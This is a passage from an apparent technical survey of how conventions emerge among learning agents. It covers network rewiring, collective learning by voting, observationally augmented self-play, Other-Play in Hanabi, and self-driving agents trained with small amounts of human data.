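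For the two kinds of Q-learner, even a low probability of observing drastically cut the time to agreement, which matters if observation takes substantial resources. The effect was strongest on networks with large diameters. Agents using HCR, by contrast, took longer to agree the more they observed. The thesis attributes this to their lack of exploration. Seeing a majority choose another action can push an agent away from the one its neighbourhood has already settled on, and an agent that never explores is slow to switch back.

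### Taking a claw apart

The team finally combined the two instruments, so that agents would rewire only where a sub-convention persisted. An agent that disagrees with a partner first checks its neighbours to see whether the two are on a frontier between conventions. On a scale-free network, they are if each has more neighbours on its own side than on the other. If the two are on a frontier, the agent replaces a link to another member of its own group with a link to a random agent, whereas simple rewiring would have dropped the partner it disagreed with.

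In the claw above, the centre has three neighbours who play B and one who plays A. Replacing one dependant with an A player makes the numbers equal, so both actions give an average reward of 0. After a second replacement, three of its four neighbours play A, and switching to A gives an average reward of +0.5. The centre now has a reason to join the majority, and its remaining dependant will follow. However, a dropped dependant with no other link would be left without a partner, so this method can also break up a network.

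On scale-free networks, the combined instrument led to full agreement and was faster than rewiring alone. *Social Instruments for Convention Emergence* (Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen, 2011) reports an average improvement in time of 43% across different tolerances, though the combined instrument also rewired more links. On ring lattices it was no faster, but at low tolerances it cut the number of rewired links by up to half, because agents changed partners only when they were on a frontier. The same three researchers developed the method further in a 2013 journal article.

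All these versions of rewiring assume that agents can choose their partners, which is plausible for programs on the internet but less so for robots along an assembly line or drivers on a road. Later researchers looked for methods with weaker requirements. Wang, Ren and Zhang (2018), in *A cyclical social learning strategy for robust convention emergence*, proposed a learning strategy that uses only local information and proved that a population can establish a convention with it.

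Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *From Local to Global Norm Emergence*, kept the existing links and added new ones. Because each new link takes effort, they tried to dissolve self-reinforcing structures with as few as possible. Adding links cannot split a network, but converting a claw may take more of them. If the claw's centre has three dependants and one outside link, two extra links to A players only bring it to a tie. With a third, four of its seven neighbours play A, and switching gives it a payoff of about +0.14.

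## Yu and colleagues: learning from all neighbours at once

Villatoro and colleagues tried to help populations agree by changing whom agents met or what they saw. Chao Yu, then at the University of Wollongong in Australia, and colleagues left the network unchanged and had each agent interact with all its neighbours at every step. They call this collective learning in *Emergence of Social Norms through Collective Learning in Networked Agent Societies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). They compared it with pairwise learning, which most earlier studies used and in which an agent meets one random neighbour per step. Collective learning produced a convention in far fewer steps but did not reduce the number of encounters needed.

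### One action for every neighbour

A collective learner keeps separate estimates for each neighbour. In the matching game, an agent with 12 neighbours stores 24 numbers, one for A and one for B against each of them. At every step, all the agents do the following at the same time:

1. For each neighbour, the agent picks the action with the higher estimate against that neighbour, or occasionally a random action.
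2. It treats these picks as votes and chooses the action with the most support.
3. It plays that one action with all its neighbours and receives a reward from each encounter.
4. It uses each reward to update its estimate for that action against that neighbour.

Suppose the estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues used. An agent and five of its 12 neighbours play A, while the other seven play B. The agent's estimate for A rises to 0.1 against the five and falls to −0.1 against the seven. At the next step it has five votes for A and seven for B, so it switches to B.

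At first, the agents behave much like Delgado's majority-rule agents, which also responded to all their neighbours at once. Later, the estimates reflect earlier interactions, so after ten matches in a row on A with the same neighbour, it takes five mismatches to change that neighbour's vote.

A collective learner has to know which reward came from which neighbour, whereas the agents in Sen's experiments could not recognise their partners. The method therefore suits machines with fixed connections better than strangers on a road, although Yu and colleagues tested it on the side-of-the-road game.

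### Three ways to count the votes

In the simplest version, majority voting, each neighbour counts once. The team also tried two weighted votes. In the degree-weighted vote, a neighbour's weight is its number of links divided by the total for all the agent's neighbours, so hubs have more influence. In the performance-weighted vote, the weight depends on how often the agent has recently matched that neighbour:

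new weight = old weight + β × (s − old weight)

Here s is 1 if their last encounter was a match and 0 otherwise, and β is a learning rate. Each weight starts at 1 divided by the neighbour's number of links, so hubs begin with little influence.

With three actions and four neighbours, each method can choose a different winner:

| Neighbour | Best action against it | Links | Performance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
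| 1 | A | 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 10 | 0.3 |
| 4 | C | 4 | 0.9 |

| Vote | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Degree-weighted | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B |
| Performance-weighted | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | C |

Yu and colleagues describe a neighbour with a high performance weight as more trustworthy. But the agent plays the same action with everyone, so the weight also reflects its own habits. The agent matches neighbour 4 so often because it has mostly been playing C. The performance-weighted vote therefore tends to keep an agent doing what it already does, which is unhelpful before a convention exists.

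### Seven steps instead of 33

In the main experiment, 100 Q-learning agents played on a small-world network with an average of 12 neighbours each, using majority voting and an exploration rate of 0.1. The team tested two exploration methods. Agents either cast some of their votes at random or sometimes played a random action instead of the one that won the vote. All 1,000 runs of each method reached 90% agreement.

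| Method | Steps to T90 | Final average reward | Runs won by left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise learning | 33 | 0.80 | 506 / 494 |
| Collective, exploring before the vote | 7 | 0.99 | 493 / 507 |
| Collective, exploring after the vote | 10 | 0.80 | 522 / 478 |

The rewards differ because of exploration. Two agents that prefer the same action but explore 10% of the time match in about 90.5% of encounters and earn 0.81 on average, close to the 0.80 in the table.

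Voting cancels most of this randomness when an agent has several neighbours. If an agent prefers A against all 12 neighbours, each vote has a 5% chance of going to B, but B wins only with at least seven votes or by winning a six-six tie, which happens less than once in 100,000 steps. An agent with only one neighbour still goes against its preference 5% of the time.

Exploring after the vote may also look slower than it is. If the team counted the actions agents played, about 94.4% of agents that explored after the vote had to prefer an action before 90% played it, compared with hardly more than 90% of agents that explored before the vote.

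The speed comes from the size of the sample. Suppose 60% of the population plays A and an agent's neighbours are a random sample of it. Any one neighbour plays A with probability 60%, but a vote among 12 neighbours favours A about 75% of the time. If every agent followed such a vote, the share playing A would rise from 60% to 75% in one step and to about 97% in the next. Real populations take longer because they start from an even split and agents' estimates still partly reflect earlier rounds.

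The network also made quick agreement easier. The program rewired each link with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 in Delgado's small-world networks, so the result was close to a random network.

### Counting encounters instead of steps

An agent has many more encounters per step in collective learning than in pairwise learning. In seven steps, a collective learner with 12 neighbours has about 84 encounters. A pairwise learner starts one encounter per step and, on average, is chosen as the partner in another. Over 33 steps, it therefore learns from 33 encounters if only the agent that starts an encounter learns, and from about 66 if both do.

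By this count, collective learning needed between 1.3 and 2.5 times as many encounters, or more when agents explored after the vote. Neither method needed especially few encounters compared with the 16 plays per agent that were enough for most of Shoham and Tennenholtz's populations, although in those populations any two agents could meet and none explored.

Yu and colleagues conclude that collective learning is more efficient. This is true if time is the main constraint and agents can interact with all their neighbours at once, as linked processors might. If each encounter uses scarce bandwidth or energy, pairwise learning does better. A driver who meets one car at a time would not benefit from the fewer steps that collective learning takes.

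The same issue affects the team's finding that populations agreed in fewer steps when agents had more neighbours. They attributed this to clustering, but more neighbours also mean more encounters per step. If 60% of the population plays A, a vote among four neighbours favours A about 65% of the time, and a vote among 20 favours it about 81% of the time. This difference would speed up agreement even without clustering.

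### Noise, more actions and other networks

Collective learning had a clearer advantage when rewards were unreliable. The team gave each reward a 20% chance of being off by a fixed amount, which they varied from 1 to 5. Collective learners still reached high levels of agreement quickly, while pairwise learners were slower and agreed less fully. If an agent's estimates are 0.30 for A and 0 for B, and a match on A gives a reward of −4 instead of 1, the estimate for A falls to −0.13. A pairwise learner would then switch to B, but only one of a collective learner's 12 votes would change.

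Q-learners again agreed fastest, followed by WoLF-PHC agents and then agents using fictitious play, the order Sen and colleagues had found. Mixed populations fell in between. The result for WoLF-PHC is doubtful, however, because the paper gives a learning rate of 0.04 for winning and 0.01 for losing, the reverse of what "win or learn fast" requires. Either this is a misprint or the simulations used a different algorithm.

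Larger populations, from 50 up to 1,000 agents, took longer to agree. So did populations with more actions to choose from, up to 20, as in Villatoro's thesis. One reason is the larger number of rival local conventions. Another likely reason is that a Q-learner gets less information from a mismatch. An agent that receives a reward of −1 can infer what its neighbour played if there are two actions, but can rule out only one action if there are 20.

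On grids and on small-world networks with four neighbours per agent, majority and degree-weighted voting did better than pairwise learning throughout. Performance-weighted voting was very slow at first but later overtook pairwise learning, as one would expect if it initially reinforces each agent's own habits. On scale-free networks, all three voting methods did about equally well, and better than pairwise learning.

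Each new agent joined those scale-free networks with one link, so the networks should have contained many of the claws that Villatoro and colleagues described. If the centre of a claw has three dependants playing B and one outside neighbour playing A, majority voting keeps it on B. A degree-weighted vote could switch it to A, because an outside neighbour with more than three links outweighs three dependants with one link each. The team compared the votes by average reward, which would hardly show this difference because few encounters cross the border of a claw.

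### Games that a single vote could not solve

In the team's next paper, *Collective learning for the emergence of social norms in networked multiagent systems* (2014), Yu, Zhang and Ren added agents that never learn. Hao, Sun and colleagues, including Yu, then tried the method on harder games in *Heuristic collective learning for efficient and robust emergence of social norms* (2015). The 2013 version succeeded only in matching games and failed in yielding games, where pairwise learning succeeded.

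The reason is that a collective learner plays one action with everyone. If three agents are all neighbours of one another and can only go or yield, at least two must choose the same action, and those two fail to coordinate. Hao and colleagues therefore had each agent keep separate estimates for two roles and hold a separate vote for each. The program assigned the roles at random in each encounter.

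Yu and colleagues also studied a game with a large penalty for one kind of mismatch. Two agents each received 10 if both chose A or both chose C, and 7 if both chose B. If one chose A and the other C, each lost 30, and any other mismatch gave both 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, B gains 2.33 on average, while A and C each lose 6.67. Ordinary learners therefore tend to settle on B, although they would all do better if everyone chose A or everyone chose C.

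To counter this, Hao and colleagues added a bonus to each estimate:

score = Q + w × f × R

R is the highest reward the action has earned, f is how often it has earned that reward, and w sets the size of the bonus. Against a random partner, the bonus is 3.33w for A and 2.33w for B, so A overtakes B only if w is above 9. With the bonus and the separate roles, agents reached one of the better conventions, even when the payoffs varied at random. *Efficient and Robust Emergence of Norms through Heuristic Collective Learning* (2017) extended the tests to fixed agents and isolated groups.

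### Agents that adjust how they learn

In the 2013 experiments, the programmers had chosen the learning and exploration rates in advance. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2016), in *An Adaptive Learning Framework for Efficient Emergence of Social Norms*, a short paper with Sen and Hao, let agents change these rates as they went along. The agents returned to meeting one random neighbour per step:

1. The agent plays the matching game and stores its action and reward in a short memory.
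2. It picks the action that has served it best, meaning either the one with the highest average reward or the one it has used most.
3. It compares this action and its reward with a neighbour's, and adopts one of the two as its guide. The neighbour's action is more likely to become the guide if it has earned more.
4. If the agent has just played the guide action, it counts itself as winning and lowers its learning rate, its exploration rate or both. Otherwise it raises them.
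5. It updates its estimate using the new learning rate.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Adaptive Learning Behaviours for Consensus Formation in Human Societies*, report detailed results for the same approach. With their settings, the comparison in the third step was nearly random. Average rewards lie between −1 and 1, and even the largest possible difference gives the better action only about a 55% chance of becoming the guide. An agent therefore learns from the guide mainly whether a neighbour favours the same action, and little about which action earns a higher reward.

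The table shows results for 100 agents with four actions on a small-world network, over 10,000 runs. The step counts are presumably averages over the successful runs.

| What agents adjust | Runs reaching 90% | Steps | Runs reaching 100% | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.9% | 2,212 | 46.5% | 4,450 |
| Learning rate | 84.2% | 1,969 | 71.6% | 4,077 |
| Exploration rate | 91.7% | 1,692 | 91.6% | 1,735 |
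| Both | 98.4% | 818 | 98.4% | 862 |

Adjusting exploration mattered most for the last tenth of the population. Agents explored more when their neighbours disagreed with them, which helped break up local conventions, and stopped exploring once they agreed. When agents adjusted only their learning rate, the last tenth still took about 2,000 more steps.

The agents that made no adjustments explored only 1% of the time, which probably put them at a disadvantage. In 2013, pairwise learners that explored 10% of the time had all reached 90% agreement, in 33 steps. The comparison is rough because the 2013 agents had two actions instead of four and a less clustered network, but a higher fixed exploration rate might have produced some of the improvement that came from adjusting.

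Adaptive learning did not always produce full agreement. In small-world networks with only four neighbours per agent, 38.9% of runs reached full agreement when both rates adjusted, compared with 1.8% when neither did.

On scale-free networks, agents that adjusted their exploration reached full agreement in only 3% of runs when each new agent joined with one link. When each joined with two, they reached it in every run, in an average of 228 steps. This is good evidence for Villatoro's explanation of why scale-free populations fail to agree, because a second link means that new agents no longer depend on a single neighbour, which removes the simplest kind of claw.

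More exploration could also prevent agreement. Yu and colleagues found that when agents had 50 or 100 actions to choose from and could raise their exploration rates to 80% or more, the rates stayed high and no convention formed within 10,000 steps. An agent that explores more causes more mismatches, which lead its partners to explore more. Lower limits on the exploration rate avoided this problem. With only four or ten actions, high limits sped up agreement.

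### Ten billion possible lexicons

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence*, responded to large numbers of actions by bringing back some central guidance. They divided the population into groups, each with a supervisor that collected its members' actions and rewards, then forbade actions that scored poorly and recommended better ones. In a six-action version of the game with expensive mistakes, these agents reached one of the best conventions, while two earlier methods settled on an inferior one. The method works only if agents will report to a supervisor and obey it.

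Wang, Lu and colleagues (2018), another team that included Hao, divided the convention into parts instead, in *Efficient Convention Emergence through Decoupled Reinforcement Social Learning with Teacher-Student Mechanism*. Their agents had to agree on a lexicon that gave one word for each of ten concepts. With ten words available for each concept, there were 10 to the power of 10 possible lexicons, too many for an agent to keep an estimate for each.

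In each conversation, however, two agents talk about a single concept and succeed if they use the same word. An agent can therefore learn each concept separately, with ten estimates for each, or 100 in all. This works because each word is useful on its own, and it would not work for a convention whose parts were useful only in combination.

The agents also shared what they had learned. In one method, multiple-Q, an agent used its neighbours' value estimates as well as its own. In the other, multiple-R, it averaged its past rewards for a word with those of its neighbours. Both methods gave more weight to neighbours with more links, as the degree-weighted vote of 2013 did. Agents could also ask others which word to use and did so less often as they gained experience.

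The populations had 1,000 agents with an average of 20 neighbours. Wang and colleagues compared their methods with earlier ones in which agents copied parts of one another's lexicons. The best of these, by Hasan and colleagues, also let agents change their links. The table gives the number of episodes, each a series of conversations, before 90% of agents shared a complete lexicon.

| Method | Random network | Small-world | Scale-free |
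|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-Q | 20,542 | 17,564 | 18,624 |
| Multiple-R | 14,224 | 13,735 | 18,688 |
| Multiple-R with advice | 12,968 | 12,534 | 16,162 |
| Hasan and colleagues | 48,712 | 31,422 | Not reached |

The new methods were clearly faster, but the experiment does not separate the effect of splitting the lexicon from that of sharing information. A comparison with ordinary Q-learners that learned each concept separately and shared nothing would have separated the two. Wang and colleagues left out earlier reinforcement learners because they considered such learners suitable only for small sets of conventions, although Yu and colleagues had tested theirs with up to 200 actions.

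On the random network, the fastest method took 5,396 episodes to reach 80% agreement and another 7,572 to reach 90%. One likely reason for the slowdown is that agents avoided using the same word for two concepts. Once all ten words are in use, an agent cannot correct one without changing another, so any two different complete lexicons differ in at least two places. Agents whose lexicons differ in exactly two places still understand each other in 80% of conversations if all concepts come up equally often, so they have little reason to change. Wang and colleagues found that most conversations could succeed even when no single lexicon was dominant.

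## Lerer and Peysakhovich: joining a group that already has a convention

All the populations described so far began without a convention, and the question was whether their members would come to agree on one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games*, asked how an agent could prepare to join a group that already has a convention by training mostly in simulation, with only a few observations of how the group's members behave. For example, a self-driving car that has learned to drive on the right will crash in Britain, because the other drivers will not change sides for one newcomer. The paper's revised version appeared in 2019 as *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*.

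In self-play, one program controls every player and improves all of them together. This works well for chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If self-play converges in a two-player game of this kind, it has found an equilibrium strategy, which is safe against any opponent. If it converges in a coordination game, it has also found an equilibrium, but such games have several, and chance events during training can decide which one it finds. Two programmers who run the same code may therefore end up with agents that do well with their own training partners but badly with each other.

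### When two conventions are incompatible

In the matching game, following a convention means playing a single action. In a Markov game, where earlier actions change the circumstances of later ones, a convention is a set of policies, one for each agent. A policy gives an action for every situation that the agent may observe. Let π be one such set and π′ another. Lerer and Peysakhovich call them incompatible if two conditions hold:

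- Everyone earns a high payoff when all follow π, and also when all follow π′.
- For at least one agent i, the combination in which i follows π and all the others follow π′ is not an equilibrium, and i earns a low payoff.

"Everyone plays A" and "everyone plays B" both meet the two conditions in the matching game. An agent that earns 1 per encounter in its own group earns −1 in a group that follows the other convention.

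The definition of equilibrium here is weak. It requires agents to respond well only in situations that come up during play, since learning agents find out little about any others. A newcomer that acts oddly may therefore cause trouble in a second way, by leading the group into situations that none of its members met in training.

### Adding a few observations to self-play

The newcomer trains in an accurate simulator with known rewards. It also has a small set of observations, each pairing a state with the action a group member took in it. There are far too many possible policies for the programmer to list every equilibrium of the game and choose the one that makes these observations most likely.

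Observationally augmented self-play, the method Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed, builds the observations into training instead. Each simulated agent i learns to maximise

expected reward of π_i against the other agents + λ × Σ log π_i(a | s)

The sum covers every observed action a that the group member in agent i's position took in state s. An agent that gives an observed action a probability of 0.9 loses 0.11 on this term, one that gives it 0.5 loses 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 loses 4.6. The term therefore most heavily penalizes policies that nearly rule out what the group does. The weight λ sets how much the term counts relative to reward. At 0 the method is ordinary self-play, and at very high values it is close to pure imitation. Lerer and Peysakhovich used λ = 1 in all their experiments.

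The method needs few observations because it assumes that the group has already reached an equilibrium, and there are far fewer equilibria than policies. For example, seeing one car drive on the left is good evidence against the right-hand convention, and the agent can learn how to turn, queue and avoid collisions through self-play, without further data.

However, the added term can create equilibria that the original game does not have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B, and each earns the share of the other four who made the same choice. The conventions are "everyone chooses A" and "everyone chooses B". The data contain a single observation, of agent 1 choosing A. If the other four choose B, agent 1 earns 1 from B and 0 from A, so choosing A with probability p is worth

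1 − p + λ log p

This is highest at p = λ if λ is below 1, and at p = 1 otherwise. With λ = 1, agent 1 always chooses A, which fits the data perfectly but earns nothing because the other four agents choose B. Those four earn 0.75 each from B and would earn 0.25 by switching to A, so they keep choosing B.

To rule out such results, λ has to shrink towards zero as training continues. In the example, agent 1 then returns to B and the false equilibrium disappears. But all five agents then choose B, although the observation came from a group that chose A. The observations therefore have to influence agents early, before most of them have settled on the wrong convention. In their experiments, Lerer and Peysakhovich found little difference between a fixed λ and a shrinking one.

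### Theorem 1: a larger basin of attraction

The basin of attraction of a convention is the set of starting policies from which self-play ends up at that convention. Theorem 1, in the 2019 version, concerns games with Markov strategic complements. Roughly, these are games in which an agent has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the others follow it. In such games, observations of a convention can enlarge its basin of attraction and never shrink it. The proof has two steps:

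1. Training on the observations moves the agents' starting policies towards the convention.
2. Strategic complements preserve this head start. Agents whose partners are closer to the convention have at least as much reason to move towards it, so at every later point in training they are at least as close as they would have been without the data. If the original starting policies led to the convention, the adjusted ones do too.

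Two agents playing the matching game can illustrate the effect. Let p₁ and p₂ be their starting probabilities of playing A, and suppose each agent adjusts its probability in proportion to A's payoff minus B's. They end up at A whenever p₁ + p₂ is above 1, which is true of half of all starting points. Now suppose an observation of agent 1 playing A moves p₁ 30% of the way towards 1. The agents then reach A if 0.3 + 0.7p₁ + p₂ is above 1, which is true of 65% of starting points. If p₂ also moves 30% of the way towards 1, the share rises to 84%, and every starting point that led to A before still does.

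Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) point out in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* that the theorem's proof covers data used only to set the starting policies, whereas in their experiments Lerer and Peysakhovich kept training on the data throughout. The false equilibrium in the five-agent example can arise only when training on the data continues. Neural networks may also weaken the first step of the proof, because changing a network's response to one state can change its responses to others, possibly for the worse.

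Strategic complements can fail when a convention assigns roles. Suppose a load needs two carriers, a third would only get in the way, and the convention is that robots 1 and 2 carry it. If robot 3 has started carrying by mistake, robot 2 should help it as long as robot 1 stays away. But once robot 1 follows the convention and joins in, robot 2 does better to break the convention by keeping clear.

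Economists have found that related conditions are hard to meet in games with several steps. Echenique, in *Extensive-form games and strategic complementarities*, concluded that the games satisfying them are "a very restrictive class". Feng and Sabarwal (2019), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2× 2 Games*, studied games in which two players each choose between two actions, then choose again in a second game that depends on the first result. If the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of meeting the usual conditions would be zero.

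A looser definition, under which each player's best response must rise with the other's strategy, includes many more of these games. But when all outcomes have different payoffs, a player's best first move can depend on the partner's first move but not on what the partner plans to do next. This is a severe limit for conventions, because whether a person should set out for a meeting place depends on whether the other will wait there. Both definitions require all the actions in a game to be ranked from low to high, and Theorem 1 may not. The results therefore do not carry over directly, though they are still a good reason to check the assumption in each game.

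### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in three small simulated worlds. In each, they trained a group, recorded some of its members' actions at regular intervals, and used the recordings to train a newcomer separately. They then placed the newcomer among agents that had finished learning.

In the traffic game, ten agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each goal they reach. An agent loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Each agent knows the direction and distance of its goal but sees only the agents near it. Training lasted 800,000 episodes, and the collision penalty rose gradually over the first half because agents could otherwise get stuck in a policy of never moving. In 20 separate runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, although no reward depended on the side. An agent trained in one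 kind of group earned much less when placed in the other kind.

In the second game, only the speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and it can send one of 20 symbols to a listener that has to reach the goal. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so two pairs that train separately are very unlikely to arrive at the same language. A speaker's policy is only three choices, and three observations can reveal all of them if they cover different landmarks. A listener has much more to copy because it must learn both what the symbols mean and how to move.

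The third game is a Stag Hunt on an 8-by-8 grid. Two agents can each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag at the same moment and earn 5 points each. Stepping on the stag alone earns nothing. Early in training, the partner wanders at random and is on any given square about one time in 64, so stepping on the stag earns roughly 0.08 points on average. The agents learn to collect plants, and then neither has much reason to try for the stag. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. To produce partners that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards, making plants worth nothing and giving 0.1 points for reaching the stag alone.

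| Newcomer | Self-play alone | Imitation alone | Self-play with observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver among nine others | Does well only if it happens to learn the group's side | Poor with the amounts of data tested | Compatible with a relatively small number of observations |
| Speaker | Poor | Good | Good |
| Listener | Poor | Very poor with fewer than 1,024 observations | Good with relatively few observations |
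| Partner of a hunter | Collects plants | Poor | Often hunts, given a moderate amount of data |

The pattern fits the idea that agents learn which convention to follow from observations and how to play well from self-play. Imitation was enough only for the speaker, which needed hardly any skill. In the Stag Hunt, where the conventions were not equally good, observations led agents to an equilibrium that self-play alone had never found. The newcomers that hunted earned almost as much as two hunters who had trained together.

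### What the newcomer has to know in advance

The method depends on the group having a stable convention. If the group is still changing, as some of Villatoro's populations were even after 90% of agents had agreed, old observations may point to the wrong convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich also added only one newcomer at a time, to agents that no longer learned. Among agents that still learn, a newcomer with a fixed policy would act like the fixed drivers in Sen's experiments, and several such newcomers could influence the convention they were trying to follow.

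The data in the experiments covered all the agents and recorded what each had observed when it acted. Someone watching real traffic can see that a car turned, but not where the driver was heading or what was in the mirror. The policies also depended only on the current observation, which rules out a convention such as taking turns if agents have to remember who went last. The settings, such as ten cars on a grid or three landmarks, were much simpler than real roads or languages.

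Tucker and colleagues reduced the need for complete observations by also using actions observed without their circumstances. A second network learns to distinguish the group's actions from the newcomer's, and the newcomer learns to act so that the network can't tell them apart. In the language game above, overhearing the speaker without seeing the goals would reveal which three symbols it uses. This would cut the possible languages from 6,840 to 6, and the newcomer would need complete observations to identify the right one.

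Messages with and without context also played different roles in their experiments. In a speaker-and-actor game, they gave the newcomer 4,096 messages without context and up to six complete examples, which included the context. With no complete examples or only one, the extra messages did not resolve which state went with which message. With two to four, their method clearly did better than both imitation and the original form of augmented self-play. However, the messages have to come from a representative sample of situations, or the second network would push the newcomer towards a convention that the group does not have.

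### Other-Play: avoiding arbitrary choices

Sometimes there are no observations, because the agents are meeting for the first time. For this case, Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) that an agent should avoid any strategy that depends on an arbitrary choice.

They illustrated this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point in training. But the nine are interchangeable, so an agent from another training run will probably have settled on a different one. Two strangers who each choose among the nine at random match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, whereas they earn 0.9 if both choose the tenth.

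Other-Play finds this answer by changing whom the agent trains with. Let φ be a relabelling of states and actions that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. The method maximises

average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected reward when the first player uses π₁ and the second uses a relabelled version of π₂. In practice, the program gives each player its own random relabelling in every training episode. A strategy that relies on a secret agreement about labels then fails in training, as it would with a stranger.

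Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Swapping the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so they used these swaps as the relabellings. The baseline was an existing self-play method, and some agents were also trained to predict whether a card was safe to play.

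| Training | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with training partners are almost identical in all four rows, so the problem can't be seen from them. The self-play agents had developed private codes. For example, one agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as a request to play the second. The extra task helped even more than Other-Play did by itself, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on codes.

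Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

Other-Play doesn't help a driver choose a side of the road, because left and right are interchangeable and there is no third option like the tenth lever. Without data, the driver can do no better than toss a coin. When two robots approach each other in a corridor, slowing down may be a third option, but it delays both of them at every meeting. An existing convention makes an arbitrary choice safe, so an agent that can observe one should use it.

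Even without data, Other-Play can leave agents to choose among several incompatible strategies that are all best by its measure, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They suggest that this may explain the gap of more than 8 points in the second row of the table. Adding a fixed tie-breaking rule solves the problem mathematically, and they proved that the result is optimal. But all the programmers then have to adopt the same rule in advance, and if they can do that, they could agree on a convention instead.

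### Self-driving cars and thirty minutes of human data

Human drivers have conventions, and their behaviour has been recorded extensively. Experiments with pure self-play show what agents miss without these recordings. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. The rewards favoured staying in lane and facing the right way, which encouraged agents to drive on the correct side of the road, but they did not address giving way to another car at a junction.

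The team then staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, the opposite of what the line requires. Hiding the lines from the agents changed who yielded in only one case. The agents had found a way to share the junction, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety with other drivers, because the same policy controlled both cars.

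A programmer could add a reward for every rule of the road, but Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to compute even whether a car had yielded properly. They suggested combining self-play with human data, as two other teams had already done. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a large model that imitates human drivers as a reference during self-play. Their agents received more reward for actions to which the model gave high probability, and lost reward when their action probabilities moved away from the model's. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving, the agents scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the reference model. The agents ran about ten times as fast as the reference model.

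That approach requires a great deal of human data to build the reference model. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little is enough. They trained a small network to imitate human drivers, then trained agents by self-play for 20 billion steps (about 63 years of driving). The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A penalty with weight λ = 0.075 kept their action probabilities close to the imitator's. This penalty applies in every state the agents reach, whereas augmented self-play uses the data only in observed states.

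The team tested the agents by placing one car at a time among recordings of real traffic, in 10,000 scenes that it had not used for training. The table shows the share of scenes in which the car caused a collision. The imitation column is for a leading imitation model, not the small network.

| Human driving data | Self-play alone | Imitation alone | Self-play with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | – | – |
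| 10 minutes | – | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | – | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | – | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | – | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | – | 1.6% | – |

Thirty minutes of data cut the self-play rate by two-thirds, and more data added little. As in the traffic game, the data were far from enough for imitation alone. The small network trained by imitation on the same half hour completed only 37% of scenes without colliding or leaving the road, compared with 96.8% for the agents that combined the data with self-play. These agents also kept larger distances and yielded more at junctions. Of the collisions they caused, 2% were at more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for agents trained by self-play alone.

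The gain is much smaller on a broader measure, the share of scenes completed successfully. Agents trained by self-play alone completed 96.7% of scenes, almost the same share as agents with 30 minutes of data. The agents with data caused fewer collisions but left the road more often (in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%). Self-play alone may have done so well partly because the scenes contained part of the convention. Each car started where a real car had been and had to reach the place where that car was nine seconds later, so it usually began and finished on the correct side of the road.

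Recorded drivers also can't react to an agent by braking when it pulls out or hesitating when it behaves strangely, so the test measures how well an agent fits around fixed paths. Cornelisse and colleagues found that agents trained against such recordings caused even fewer collisions in this test, at 0.2% to 0.3%, but collided with copies of themselves more often than agents trained with both self-play and human data did. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the agents trained with both caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. The team did not test any of the agents with live human drivers.

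Conventions also vary from place to place. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, use self-play to adapt a driving policy to a city for which they have no recordings. Practice on a new map can teach an agent to handle unfamiliar junctions, but not local habits that differ from those in the original data. To learn such habits, the agent would still need at least a few observations of local drivers.

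## Köster and colleagues: conventions formed in a sequential world

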